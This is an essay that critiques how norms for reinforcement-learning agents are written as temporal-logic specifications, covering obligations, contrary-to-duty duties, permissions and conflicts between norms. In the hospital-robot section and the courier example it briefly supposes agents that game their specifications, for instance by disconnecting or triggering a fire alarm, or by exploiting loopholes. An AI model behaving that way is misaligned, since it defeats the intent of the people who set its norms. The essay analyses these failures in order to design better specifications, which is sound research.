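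Neither side has given up its main claim. *No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) extended the criticism to tools that check business processes, and Governatori still maintained in the abstract of a later talk that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms. Alechina and colleagues repeated their reply in a survey article in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) and complained that people now cite Governatori's paper as an argument against specifying norms in temporal logic at all.

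### The impossibility proof

Neufeld and colleagues side with Alechina and colleagues on implicit representation. On explicit representation they go further than Governatori, since they offer a proof that it is impossible. They suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that there is an LTL operator, here written Ob(p, q), that meets two requirements:

- Ob(p, q) directly represents the statement "p is obligatory when q".
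- A run complies with O(p|q) if and only if Ob(p, q) is true of that run.

They also assume that at least one run complies with at least one obligation. For example, the run of a cyclist who always wears a helmet complies with the obligation to wear one when cycling. The proof has five steps.

1. The cyclist's run complies with the obligation, so by the second requirement Ob(helmet, cycling) is true of it.
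2. By the first requirement, the negation ¬Ob(helmet, cycling) represents the statement "a helmet is not obligatory when cycling".
3. This statement is a permission to cycle without a helmet. No run can violate a permission, so the cyclist's run complies with it.
4. Therefore ¬Ob(helmet, cycling) is also true of the run.
5. A formula and its negation are both true of the same run, which is a contradiction.

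Neufeld and colleagues conclude that the first requirement has to go, because the second is essential to their project.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the premises. The second requirement matches compliance with truth for obligations, but step 4 uses the same match for the negation of an obligation. Without that step, there is no contradiction. The formula G(cycling → helmet) meets the second requirement, and its negation, F(cycling ∧ ¬helmet), is true of runs in which the cyclist rides without a helmet at least once. That is not what "a helmet is not obligatory" means, so this formula isn't an explicit representation, but the proof no longer rules out that another formula could be one.

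Extending the second requirement to permissions would rescue the proof. But the proof would then apply to any logic in which a statement and its negation are never both true, even deontic logics that have an operator for obligation, because it uses no fact about time or LTL's operators. In a remark directly after the proof, Neufeld and colleagues explain that this is because compliance differs from truth. "A helmet is obligatory" and "a helmet is not obligatory" can't both be true, but a cyclist wearing a helmet complies with each of them, taken separately, so no such logic could match truth with compliance for both statements.

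Their conclusion is nevertheless correct, and a simpler argument supports it. Suppose helmets are compulsory in one town but not in another, and a cyclist in each town wears a helmet on every ride. The labels "cycling" and "helmet" record only what the cyclists do, so the two runs have the same labels at every step. Any LTL formula over these labels that is true of one run is therefore true of the other. But "helmets are obligatory" is true in only one of the towns, so no such formula can mean that.

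### Which duty is in force

An agent that has only a compliance specification can't always tell which duty it is under. The formula G(red → stopped), the compliance specification for O(stopped|red), is equivalent to G(¬stopped → ¬red), the compliance specification for O(¬red|¬stopped). Under the second norm, whenever the car is moving, the light ought not to be red. It might bind someone who operates traffic lights to keep the road clear for an ambulance. Exactly the same runs comply with both norms. Yet when the car is waiting at a red light, the first norm obliges it to be stopped, while the second imposes no obligation because its trigger, that the car is moving, is false.

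For a formula to say that something is obligatory, the logic must be able to represent obligations as well as events. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes the common approach of combining a deontic logic with a logic of time or action. In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025), a state can record that p is obligatory or forbidden as well as that p is true or false. An obligation is violated in a state where p is obligatory and false, and this can trigger another norm. In one of the paper's examples, people violating an obligation to stay in quarantine are forbidden to report that they are in quarantine. A permission is an explicit denial that something is forbidden, which is stronger than a lack of evidence for a prohibition.

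The same idea repairs the translation of the Privacy Act. With two extra labels, forb_personal and forb_medical, for what is currently forbidden, the relation between sections 1 and 3 becomes:

G(forb_personal ↔ ¬order)

G(forb_medical ↔ forb_personal)

In Governatori's run, both labels are true at step 1, when the firm collects both kinds of information. forb_personal ∧ personal is consistent, unlike his G¬personal ∧ personal, so it can trigger the duty to destroy the data. forb_medical ∧ medical identifies the violation that destroying the data doesn't excuse. If parliament adds consent as a ground for collecting personal information, only the first formula has to change, to G(forb_personal ↔ ¬(order ∨ consent)). The second formula then extends the permission to medical information.

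Both formulas are ordinary LTL. Soldà and colleagues show that a fragment of their logic, large enough for all the examples in their paper, translates into LTL formulas of manageable size. Their method includes turning each obligation into an ordinary label, to which LTL gives no special meaning. A run in which forb_medical and medical are both true is no worse than any other until someone adds a formula to exclude it. The survey in the Journal of Applied Logics describes a related device from the logicians Anderson and Kanger, who interpreted "p is obligatory" as "if p is false, there is necessarily a violation", with a special proposition for violations. A camera can detect a red light but not a prohibition, so a program has to set labels like these by working out from the norms, at every step, which prohibitions are in force.

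## Duties that arise when another duty is broken

A driver who scrapes a parked car must leave her name and number. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a secondary duty that arises when someone breaks a primary one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists similar cases, such as readers who must pay a fine if they return library books late, and people who ought to apologise if they have hurt a friend. An agent that cannot always avoid violations needs secondary duties to specify what it should do after one. Compliance specifications handle these duties badly, partly for a reason philosophers have known since the 1960s.

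### Chisholm's puzzle

In *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963), the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a puzzle about such duties that Standard Deontic Logic cannot handle. The Encyclopedia uses a version about a promise. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. Four statements then seem true:

1. You ought to keep your promise.
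2. It ought to be that if you keep your promise, you don't apologise on Saturday.
3. If you don't keep your promise, you ought to apologise on Saturday.
4. You don't keep your promise.

The statements are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. But if k means that you keep your promise and a means that you apologise, their natural translations are O(k), O(k → ¬a), ¬k → O(a) and ¬k. The first two imply O(¬a), that you ought not to apologise, and the last two imply O(a), that you ought to. Standard Deontic Logic doesn't allow conflicting obligations, so the translation is contradictory.

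Translating statement 3 as O(¬k → a) avoids the contradiction but makes the duty to apologise empty, because the statement then follows from O(k) alone. Whenever you keep your promise, "if you don't keep it, you apologise" is true because its condition is false. For the same reason, O(k) also implies O(¬k → b), where b means that you burn your friend's house down.

Loewer and Belzer explain in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that philosophers have taken the puzzle to show that conditional obligation needs its own operator, written O(p|q) and read as "p is obligatory given q". The duty to apologise for breaking a promise is then O(a|¬k), which does not follow from the duty to keep the promise. A compliance specification undoes this improvement because it turns O(a|¬k) into G(¬k → a), whose ordinary "if … then" is true whenever its condition is false.

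### Gentle murder

A logic with time in it may be enough to solve the promise puzzle, since you ought to keep your promise until Friday and ought to apologise after that. This solution doesn't work for James Forrester's "gentle murder" (1984), because its two duties concern a single act. In *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*, Robinson (1986) says the two rules are that Smith is obliged not to murder Jones, and that it is obligatory that if Smith murders Jones, he does so gently.

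Suppose that Smith does murder Jones. It seems to follow that he ought to murder Jones gently. But anyone who murders gently murders, and in Standard Deontic Logic a person ought to do whatever follows from what he ought to do. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first rule. (Robinson notes that the full derivation also needs a special principle about adverbs.)

The rule about gentleness applies only when the ban is broken, so it is not an exception to the ban. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, illustrate the difference with rules about a cottage fence. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. As an exception, a cottage by the sea may have a fence, which can be any colour because putting it up breaks no rule. Elsewhere, a white fence is better than a brown one but still breaks the rule against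 fences.

### Full and weak compliance

Since a run can break a primary duty and fulfil the secondary one, Neufeld and colleagues distinguish two kinds of compliance. A run is fully compliant if it violates no obligation. It is weakly compliant if, for every obligation O(p|q) that it violates, it complies with some contrary-to-duty obligation O(r|q ∧ ¬p). The condition q ∧ ¬p holds exactly when the run violates O(p|q). Every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant, because it has no violations.

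In the murder case, with the labels kill and gentle, the two specifications are:

| Standard | Formula |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | G¬kill ∧ G(kill → gentle) |
| Weak compliance | G(kill → gentle) |

The second half of the full specification adds nothing, since G¬kill already implies it. The weak specification doesn't include the ban. Neufeld and colleagues prove that both results hold in general, as long as no other norm conflicts with either duty.

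Under full compliance, the secondary duty has no effect. Removing it from the normative system gives an equivalent specification. The proof has two directions:

1. If a run violates no norm in the whole system, it violates none of those that remain after the secondary duty is removed.
2. If a run violates none of the remaining norms, it never violates the primary duty. The trigger of the secondary duty is therefore never true, so the run can't violate that duty either. It complies with the whole system.

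One could replace "kill gently" with "kill while singing" and the agent would get an equivalent formula.

Under weak compliance, the primary duty has no effect. This proof also has two directions:

1. If a run weakly complies with the whole system, removing the primary duty removes a possible violation and creates no new one. The run still weakly complies.
2. If a run weakly complies with the system without the primary duty, it doesn't violate the secondary duty, since nothing could make up for that violation. Now put the primary duty back. If the run violates it, the run also fulfils the secondary duty, which makes up for the violation. So the run still weakly complies.

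This result also requires that no other norm depend on the primary duty being in force, as section 3 of the Privacy Act depends on section 1, and that the secondary duty have no contrary-to-duty obligation of its own. The second condition matters if, for example, a third rule requires a killer who was not gentle to turn himself in. If the ban on killing is in the system, a brutal killer who turns himself in is not weakly compliant, because only gentleness could make up for violating the ban. Deleting the ban makes him weakly compliant, since he has then violated only the gentleness rule and turning himself in makes up for that, so the ban does have an effect.

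The duty must also not be one that makes up for violating another duty, a condition Neufeld and colleagues leave implicit when they call the duty "primary". Otherwise, deleting it would leave nothing to make up for violations of that other duty.

### Three runs and two verdicts

The murder rules put three kinds of run in order, but neither specification reproduces that order.

| Run | Full: G¬kill | Weak: G(kill → gentle) | Order under the rules |
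|---|---|---|---|
| No killing | True | True | Best |
| Gentle killing | False | True | Second |
| Brutal killing | False | False | Worst |

Once a killing has become unavoidable, the full specification will be false however the agent kills, so it gives the agent no reason to kill gently rather than brutally. The weak specification is true whether the agent kills gently or doesn't kill at all. It is identical to the compliance specification for a different norm, "killing is forbidden unless it is gentle", which turns the secondary duty into an exception.

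The problem comes from reducing the norms to a single verdict, so no other single formula would solve it. A formula is either true or false of a run, so it can sort runs into at most two classes, and these rules require three. The labels kill and gentle are enough to tell the three runs apart, and LTL can describe all three classes if the two formulas are used together. Both formulas are true of the best run, one is true of the second, and neither is true of the worst. Alechina and colleagues likewise used a separate formula for each class of run under the Privacy Act.

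Two formulas still don't express that one class is better than another, so the order must come from elsewhere. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive it from expected values. In the basic form of their deontic logic, an agent's best available actions are those with the highest expected value, and the agent ought to ensure something if all of those actions guarantee it.

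In the murder example, the three runs could have values of 10 for no killing, 4 for a gentle killing and 0 for a brutal one. At first, the best action is not to kill, so the agent ought not to kill. If the only options left are a gentle killing and a brutal one, the gentle killing is best, so the agent ought to be gentle. Both duties come from the same three values, so the logic gives the right duties only if the values are right. If somebody gave the gentle killing a value of 12, the agent would be obliged to commit it even when it could avoid killing.

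Hatschka and colleagues use a different kind of order. Their logic programs encode norms as "weak constraints", which a solution may violate for a penalty. Each constraint has a weight, which sets the penalty, and a level. The solver first minimizes the total penalty at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties. If violating each murder rule carried a penalty of 1 at the same level, the three runs would have total penalties of 0, 1 and 2.

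Ranking runs doesn't settle which policy is best, because one policy can produce different runs. Suppose one self-driving car scrapes a parked car on 10% of its trips and always drives off, while another scrapes one on 15% of its trips and always leaves a note. The first car is fully compliant on 90% of trips and the second on 85%, but the first is weakly compliant on only 90% of trips and the second on all of them. A designer has to decide whether to prioritise full or weak compliance. Neufeld and colleagues propose training with several objectives, so that the agent aims for full compliance whenever possible and weak compliance when full compliance is unlikely. If that means always maximising the chance of full compliance first, their method would select the car that drives off.

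### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues test both specifications on their merchant game. The "pacifist" merchant must not enter dangerous cells, but if it is in one, it must negotiate with the bandits by unloading its inventory. The merchant has to pass through one dangerous area to leave the surroundings of its home, but later it can choose between a safe route and a more rewarding one through a second dangerous area. It is meant to negotiate in the first area and avoid the second.

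The synthesis algorithm only considers full compliance, so its output is equivalent to G¬at_danger. The merchant can satisfy this formula only by staying near its home. To get a specification for weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues delete the ban on dangerous cells and run the algorithm again. The result is equivalent to:

G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty))

The label "empty" means that the merchant has neither wood nor ore. This formula doesn't discourage the merchant from entering dangerous cells, and the best path Neufeld and colleagues find under it goes through both areas.

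Only the normative supervisor produced the intended path. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes it as a program that removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices, or leaves only the least bad ones if every action is forbidden.

Neufeld and colleagues chose the paths for the two formulas by hand, so the experiment compares what the formulas allow with what a supervised agent did. This hardly matters for the full specification, because it is clear from the map that the merchant cannot leave without entering a dangerous cell.

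The path for weak compliance is more doubtful, because the formula represents unloading as a change from carrying something now to carrying nothing at the next step. A merchant that meets the bandits with an empty inventory therefore violates the formula. After a successful negotiation, the merchant is still in the same cell with an empty inventory, so the formula is false if at_danger is still true there. The path through both areas satisfies the formula only if at_danger becomes false when the bandits leave.

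Even three classes of run would not be enough to pick out the intended path. A merchant that negotiates in the first area and avoids the second is weakly compliant, but so is one that negotiates in both. The only fully compliant merchant is the one that stays at home. One could add a formula that allows a single visit to a dangerous area:

G((at_danger ∧ X¬at_danger) → X G¬at_danger)

This formula means that once the merchant leaves a dangerous area, it never enters one again. On this map, the formula distinguishes the two paths. But on a map with two unavoidable dangerous areas, every route to the market would violate it, and the designer would need another formula that allows two visits.

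Neufeld and colleagues call the full specification too restrictive because it keeps the merchant at home. Whether they are right depends on how much the journey matters. In Neufeld's dissertation, the agent in this kind of case violates the primary duty only when it has no choice, but the merchant can choose to stay at home. Its norms don't include a duty to reach the market, so the intended path is justified only if trade is a good enough reason to break the ban. If the only road to the market required the merchant to kill somebody, it should stay at home.

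### When making amends is enough

Some norms may not need a third class. Neufeld separates two kinds of contrary-to-duty obligation. With a compensatory one, fulfilling the secondary duty makes up for violating the primary duty, so in theory the agent can violate the primary duty any number of times. With a sub-ideal one, the violation is still wrong, but fulfilling the secondary duty prevents a second violation. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that weak compliance works for legal compensation, as in the Privacy Act, but not for moral prohibitions such as the ban on murder.

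For compensatory duties, weak compliance is enough if the aim is only to stay within the law. But Governatori considers a firm's situation less than ideal even after it has made amends. A designer who also wants the agent to prefer not collecting the data in the first place needs more than weak compliance.

The two kinds don't correspond to law and morality either. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives Article 20 of the EU's AI Act as an example of a contrary-to-duty obligation. Under this article, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A provider that sells one unlawful system after another and promptly recalls each is weakly compliant with these two duties, but a recall doesn't give it permission to sell the next. Moral duties can also be compensatory. If you finish your housemate's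 milk and replace it before breakfast, she may have nothing left to complain about.

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* also discusses secondary duties that involve more than one agent. Its example concerns notified bodies, the organisations that check whether AI systems conform to the Act. When such a body no longer meets its obligations, the authority that supervises it has to act, for example by suspending it. If the definition of weak compliance were applied to a run that includes both parties, the body would count as weakly compliant, because the authority would make up for the body's violation by fulfilling its own duty. To prevent this, the definition needs to record who owes each duty.

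The form of the norms doesn't show which kind of duty they contain. "Don't return books late; if you do, pay a fine" and "don't kill; if you do, be gentle" have the same structure, O(¬p|⊤) and O(r|p), where ⊤ is a condition that is always true. An algorithm given only this structure can't determine whether weak compliance is acceptable. Somebody has to decide that for each pair of duties and add the decision to the system.

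### The proposal to use a richer logic

Neufeld and colleagues suggest that linear dynamic logic over finite runs (LDLf) may suit such norms better. LDLf extends LTLf with regular expressions, which can describe patterns such as "p holds at every second step". They cite work on monitoring business processes as evidence that LDLf can express weak compliance naturally. They also note that De Giacomo and colleagues had already used it in reinforcement learning.

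Replacing one LTL formula with one LDLf formula would still leave the agent with only two classes of runs, because an LDLf formula is also either true or false of a run. LTL can already express weak compliance in the murder case, though a more natural way to write the weak specification would be convenient, especially if the norms are complicated.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan don't pursue the proposal in their later papers on restraining bolts, from 2024 and 2025. They keep the norms in temporal logic and give each norm its own violation specification with a penalty attached. Neufeld had already mentioned in the dissertation that a system of several specifications could be used, for ideal and less than ideal behaviour, but in 2023 knew of no technique for building such a system into reinforcement learning.

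## Permissions, exceptions and conflicts between norms

Nobody can violate a permission, so a permission by itself doesn't rule out any runs. If a city's only traffic rule is that drivers may whistle at the wheel, every run complies, and the specification is a formula that is always true. Adding the same permission to a full traffic code doesn't change the code's specification.

Giving an explicit permission and the absence of a rule the same specification does no harm until the norms change. Suppose one city explicitly permits whistling and another has no rule about it, so their specifications are the same. If both cities then ban noise in cars, drivers can still whistle in the first, where the old permission makes an exception, but not in the second. An engineer who had kept only the formulas couldn't tell which city has the exception.

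A strong permission can have an effect only by changing an existing obligation. Adding a formula to a specification with "and" can exclude more runs, but it can never readmit a run that the specification already excludes. An exception has to readmit runs, so no formula added to G(red → stopped) can express "ambulances may pass". Neufeld and colleagues therefore write exceptions into the trigger of the obligation.

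The "environmentally friendly" merchant must not gather wood, except that it may pick up a piece if it isn't carrying any. The synthesised specification forbids picking up wood when has_wood is true, so the permission appears only as the condition has_wood.

### One rule, two exceptions and an exception to an exception

The red-light rule already has an exception for ambulances on call. Neufeld mentions another: drivers may turn right at a red light if it is safe. To keep the example small, leave out the safety condition and add a sign at some junctions that forbids the turn. In defeasible deontic logic, the four norms are:

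red ⇒O stopped

emergency ⇝O ¬stopped

right ⇝O ¬stopped

red ∧ right ∧ sign ⇒O stopped

The last rule takes priority over the third, so the sign overrides the permission to turn right. The table shows how the specification changes with each added norm.

| New norm | Compliance specification |
|---|---|
| Stop at a red light | G(red → stopped) |
| An ambulance on call may pass | G((red ∧ ¬emergency) → stopped) |
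| Anyone may turn right | G((red ∧ ¬emergency ∧ ¬right) → stopped) |
| Nobody may turn right where a sign forbids it | G((red ∧ ¬emergency ∧ (¬right ∨ sign)) → stopped) |

Only the sign could have been added as a separate formula joined with "and", because it makes the code stricter. Both permissions required changing the existing formula.

"Nobody" in the last row is slightly inaccurate, because an ambulance may still turn right past the sign. The sign rule is superior to the permission for right turns but not to the one for ambulances. If the city wants ambulances to obey the sign too, it has to add another statement of priority, which takes one line in the rule base but changes the trigger in the formula again. Repealing a norm is just as awkward. If the city abolishes right turns on red, the sign no longer matters and the whole condition (¬right ∨ sign) has to go. But the formula doesn't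 show which condition came from which norm, so the synthesis has to start again from the original norms.

The agent then has to be retrained too, because it chooses actions using estimates it learned under the old formula. Neufeld's experiments with a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man show the effect of adding one permission. Pac-Man eats pellets in a maze and avoids a ghost, but after eating a power pellet it can eat the ghost for extra points. The norms forbade eating the ghost, and during training a theorem prover checked each action and penalised forbidden ones. The trained agent ate an average of 0.14 ghosts per game, compared with 0.85 for an agent trained without norms. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost and retrained the agent, the average returned to 0.85. This system needed retraining even though it had no formula to rebuild, so the problem applies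 to learned behaviour in general. Neufeld and colleagues also list retraining as a weakness of the first normative restraining bolts, and they designed their 2025 version partly to let people suspend norms after training.

### Two duties that clash

Suppose a hospital robot must always stay in its ward, and must leave the ward whenever the fire alarm sounds. With the labels ward and alarm, the compliance specifications are G ward and G(alarm → ¬ward). Each is correct for its own norm. Joined with "and", they can both hold at a step only if the robot is in the ward and the alarm is silent. The joint formula is therefore equivalent to:

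G(ward ∧ ¬alarm)

Neither norm requires the alarm to stay silent. But a robot that learns to maximize the probability that this formula is true has a reason to disconnect the alarm. Once the alarm has sounded, the formula is false whether the robot leaves or stays.

A published pair of norms has the same structure. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses a larger Pac-Man game in which one norm forbids eating ghosts and another requires Pac-Man to eat one before its score reaches 100. Pac-Man violates the second norm only if it reaches 100 points without having eaten a ghost. A single formula for both norms would therefore be true of exactly those games in which Pac-Man eats no ghost and keeps its score below 100, although neither norm requires a low score.

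Neufeld and colleagues argue that a single LTL specification can't handle conflicts between norms, so they give each norm its own penalty. When a ban on eating ghosts conflicted with a deadline for eating one, their best agent ate about one ghost per game and missed the deadline in fewer than 4% of games. This is close to the desired behavior if the deadline matters more than the ban, as they assume. They also test a version that permits eating the blue ghost. This removes the conflict because the ban then covers only the orange ghost, and Pac-Man can meet the deadline by eating the blue one.

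The synthesis algorithm treats the hospital robot differently, because the prover looks for conflicts before there is any formula. The rules are:

⇒O ward

alarm ⇒O ¬ward

If neither rule is superior, they block each other whenever the alarm sounds, and the prover derives no obligation. The only bad state is then the one where the robot is outside the ward while the alarm is silent, so the repaired formula is G(¬alarm → ward). If the second rule is superior, the robot must leave when the alarm sounds.

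| Treatment of the two norms | Formula | While the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Joined with "and" | G(ward ∧ ¬alarm) | The run is already a failure |
| Prover, equal strength | G(¬alarm → ward) | The robot may stay or leave |
| Prover, alarm rule superior | G((¬alarm → ward) ∧ (alarm → ¬ward)) | The robot must leave |

The first formula gives the robot a reason to prevent the alarm. Under the second, the alarm releases the robot from its duty to stay, so the robot has a reason to set off the alarm if it can earn more reward outside the ward.

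### What a person would want

Most people would read the two hospital norms as a rule and its exception and expect the robot to leave, but the prover needs somebody to state that priority. The same is true of a dilemma that Hatschka and colleagues attribute to Plato, in which a woman is obliged to meet a friend for dinner when her child has an emergency. In the outcome they want, she takes the child to hospital and thereby violates her duty to her friend. If the two duties cancel each other, she is equally free to go to dinner. If the duty to the child is superior, the prover gives the right instruction but no longer derives the duty to meet the friend. She then counts as having violated nothing, and a further norm requiring her to apologise for breaking an engagement would never apply.

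Letting a robot choose freely between two equally strong duties can leave it free to fulfil neither. This can't happen in the hospital example, because the robot has to be either in the ward or outside it, so it always fulfils one of the duties. But suppose that two patients in different rooms call a robot nurse at the same moment, and that each call obliges the robot to go to that patient and not to the other. With no priority between them, all these obligations cancel, and the robot is then permitted to stay at its charging point while both patients wait. A human nurse would be expected to go to one of them, and it wouldn't matter which.

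Leaving out the duties not to go to the other patient makes the problem worse. The prover then detects no conflict, because "be with patient A" and "be with patient B" are not logical opposites. It derives both obligations, and since the robot can't be in two rooms, every state in which both patients are calling is bad.

LTL can express what the nurse should do:

G((call_A ∧ call_B) → (with_A ∨ with_B))

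Neither way of combining the norms produces this formula, so someone has to foresee the double call, decide what the robot should do, and write that down as another norm.

### Suspending a norm at a price

A method that predates the term "compliance specification" handles this case better. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) also write each norm as an LTL formula that the agent should make true. A joint formula that no run can satisfy gives no basis for choosing between policies, so they keep the formulas separate and give each norm a positive weight that represents its importance.

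At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads the labels of the step. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. For a norm such as "all rooms are always clean", one dirty room would normally make the formula permanently false. Suspending the norm while the room is dirty prevents this, so the agent still has a reason to clean the room.

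The agent discounts these costs by γ, as it does rewards, and their sum is the violation cost of the run. The algorithm combines the environment with the automata of all the norms, then computes a policy with the lowest expected violation cost. While it acts, the agent reconsiders its past choices about which norms to suspend in light of what has happened since. It can pursue other goals too, but it gives the norms priority.

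When two patients call at once and each call has a weight of 10, going to one patient incurs a penalty of 10 per step and going to neither incurs 20. The robot therefore goes to one of them without a special norm for simultaneous calls.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, which it shared with a simulated human. It had up to four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
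|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them get injured | 40,000 |

In the first of four scenarios, the robot had only the cleaning norm. It couldn't always obey it, because the human kept making messes and the battery kept running down. The robot cleaned for as long as it could, then suspended the norm to recharge, since an empty battery would have meant suspending the norm forever.

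In the second scenario, a puddle would damage the robot if the robot vacuumed it up, but would evaporate in three steps. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for waiting was 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, while the penalty for vacuuming was at least 200. The robot waited, and if the human made a mess in the other room in the meantime, it cleaned that mess.

The third scenario replaced the puddle with broken glass, which would injure the human if he or she walked in. The chance of that was 0.125 at each step, so leaving the glass for one step carried an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot vacuumed up the glass, since the damage to itself carried a penalty of only 200.

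In the last scenario, the robot could also warn the human, who was on the phone. Interrupting the call had an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, because the robot needed one step to reach the human and there was a 0.8 chance that the call would still be going on. After the warning, the robot could leave the glass on the floor and suspend the cleaning norm forever, for a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 was less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupted the call and left the glass.

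These choices seem sensible, but they show only that the algorithm finds the option with the lowest penalty in four situations that its designers set up, with weights that they picked. The last result also depends on γ. With γ = 0.999, the total penalty for suspending the cleaning norm forever would be 1,000 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. It would do so under the same norms, only because it discounts future violations less. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

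They also acknowledge two practical limits. The method needs a complete model of how the environment behaves, and its time and memory requirements grow exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, every ordinary action already has 2⁴ = 16 combinations of "keep" and "suspend". Neufeld and colleagues add that the paper doesn't mention permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations.

### Dilemmas of the agent's own making

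One could object that a carefully written set of norms would contain few conflicts. If someone ranks every pair of norms that can clash, the prover can always determine which one takes priority, and the synthesised formula never has to cover a tie. Such a ranking settles the fire alarm and the child's emergency. Hatschka and colleagues describe how to build one from pairwise comparisons, and they use additive weights when several small duties together matter as much as a large one. They concede that some normative systems may contain duties that nobody can compare.

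A strict ranking of norms also works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so if the garage is perfectly safe, the car never leaves it, whatever its other norms require. They prefer penalties that let a large gain on a less important norm outweigh a small loss on a more important one.

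Even when a ranking gives the right action, it doesn't take into account how the agent got into the dilemma. Neufeld raised this problem in 2022 for training guided by a theorem prover. When a stronger norm overrides a weaker one, an agent that follows the stronger norm counts as fully compliant and gets no penalty for breaking the weaker one. This is fair to a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, since the driver didn't cause the emergency. But if the agent's own actions are the reason it can't obey all its norms, Neufeld suggests that we might want to penalise whatever it does next, by different amounts for different actions.

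Suppose a courier robot promises to deliver medicine to one customer and a parcel to another, both at noon, on opposite sides of town. Medicine has priority, so at noon the duty to deliver the parcel lapses, and the robot complies with its norms even though it misses the parcel delivery. If it earns a reward for each order it accepts, it will learn to accept both every time.

Here the joint formula, which did badly with the fire alarm, gives the better result. It can be true only if the two promises never fall due together, so the courier has a reason to turn down the second order. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method gives the courier a similar reason, because it penalises breaking either promise. But it penalises every suspension, whoever caused the conflict. A taxi that minimised these penalties would have a reason to avoid people who might need a fast ride to hospital.

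An engineer could give the courier a label for each promise and add a norm against making two promises that conflict. This solves the courier's problem, but only because someone anticipated it. Neufeld left open the general question of how to distinguish conflicts an agent has caused from those it has encountered.

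## Norms about actions, and terms the agent has no label for

The label "stopped" describes a state of the car. Many norms are about an agent's actions, which state labels don't record. Neufeld and colleagues give two examples in which this makes their synthesis algorithm go wrong.

In the first, stopping is an action, and the norm is O(stop|red_light). When the light is red, the prover derives O(stop) but can't derive stop, because the state doesn't record what the driver is about to do. The algorithm therefore marks every red light as bad, even for a driver who stops.

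The other norm forbids drinking while driving. A state in which "driving" is true contains no violation, so the algorithm accepts it, but a driver who takes a drink in that state breaks the norm. (This assumes that the prover treats any action it hasn't been told about as not performed. Otherwise it couldn't derive ¬drink, and it would mark driving itself as bad.)

### Describing an action by what it changes

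Neufeld and colleagues' remedy is a second algorithm, which replaces each action with a description of the states before and after it. They call this description a transition. For "extract", the condition before is at_tree and the condition after is at_wood. The algorithm starts from the bad sets that the first one found:

1. Take a set Γ of labels and one transition, and add the name of its action to the facts.
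2. Run the prover and list everything that is obligatory.
3. If the agent meets every obligation and Γ is marked as bad, remove the mark and record the action as mandatory in Γ.
4. If the agent fails to meet some obligation and Γ is not marked as bad, record the action as prohibited in Γ.
5. Do this for every set of labels and every transition.

The results become LTL formulas, in which Γ stands for its labels joined with "and":

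| Recorded as | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | G(Γ → (before ∧ X after)) |
| Prohibited | G(Γ → ¬(before ∧ X after)) |

Suppose stopping can begin in any state and always leaves the car stationary. The red-light norm then becomes G(red_light → X¬moving), and a red light alone no longer violates it. For drinking, we could use a label that is true while the driver's cup is full, which gives G(driving → ¬(cup_full ∧ X¬cup_full)). A driver who empties her cup in one go violates this formula, but so does one who spills it.

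The printed algorithm has another problem when more than one action would comply. Suppose a merchant in danger must negotiate, and both unloading its goods and paying in gold count as negotiating. If the algorithm tries unloading first, it removes the mark from Γ and records unloading as mandatory. When it gets to paying, Γ is no longer bad and no obligation is unmet, so it records nothing. The resulting formula requires the merchant to unload, so a merchant that pays instead violates it. The correct formula would join the two actions with "or". Recording both as mandatory wouldn't help, because the two formulas would be joined with "and", which would require the merchant to do both at once. The problem doesn't affect the published case study, where unloading is the only way to negotiate.

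Neufeld and colleagues make weaker claims for this algorithm than for the first. They warn that a single formula may not cover every change an action can cause, and that a formula that does may also describe other actions. They use the environmentally friendly merchant to demonstrate the second problem.

### The merchant and the cut wood

This merchant's norms ban picking up wood only indirectly, because picking up wood counts as deforestation, which counts as not being environmentally friendly. The norms make an exception for a merchant with no wood, so a merchant that obeys them and otherwise earns as much as it can should arrive at the market with exactly one piece of wood.

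Neufeld and colleagues describe "pickup" by at_wood before and at_collected after. The algorithm's output simplifies to:

G((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬X at_collected)

This works because a merchant in a cell with wood can make at_collected true at the next step only by picking up the wood. The best path under the formula matches the path of a merchant guided by the normative supervisor. On both paths, the merchant still cuts down trees whose wood it may not take, because cutting them down earns a small reward of its own.

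A stricter variant closes this loophole by making extraction count as deforestation too. A new norm says that if the merchant is permitted to pick up wood, it is also permitted to extract it. This has the same form as section 3 of the Privacy Act, where one permission depends on another, and the prover handles it without difficulty. With "extract" described by at_tree before and at_wood after, the specification gains a second part:

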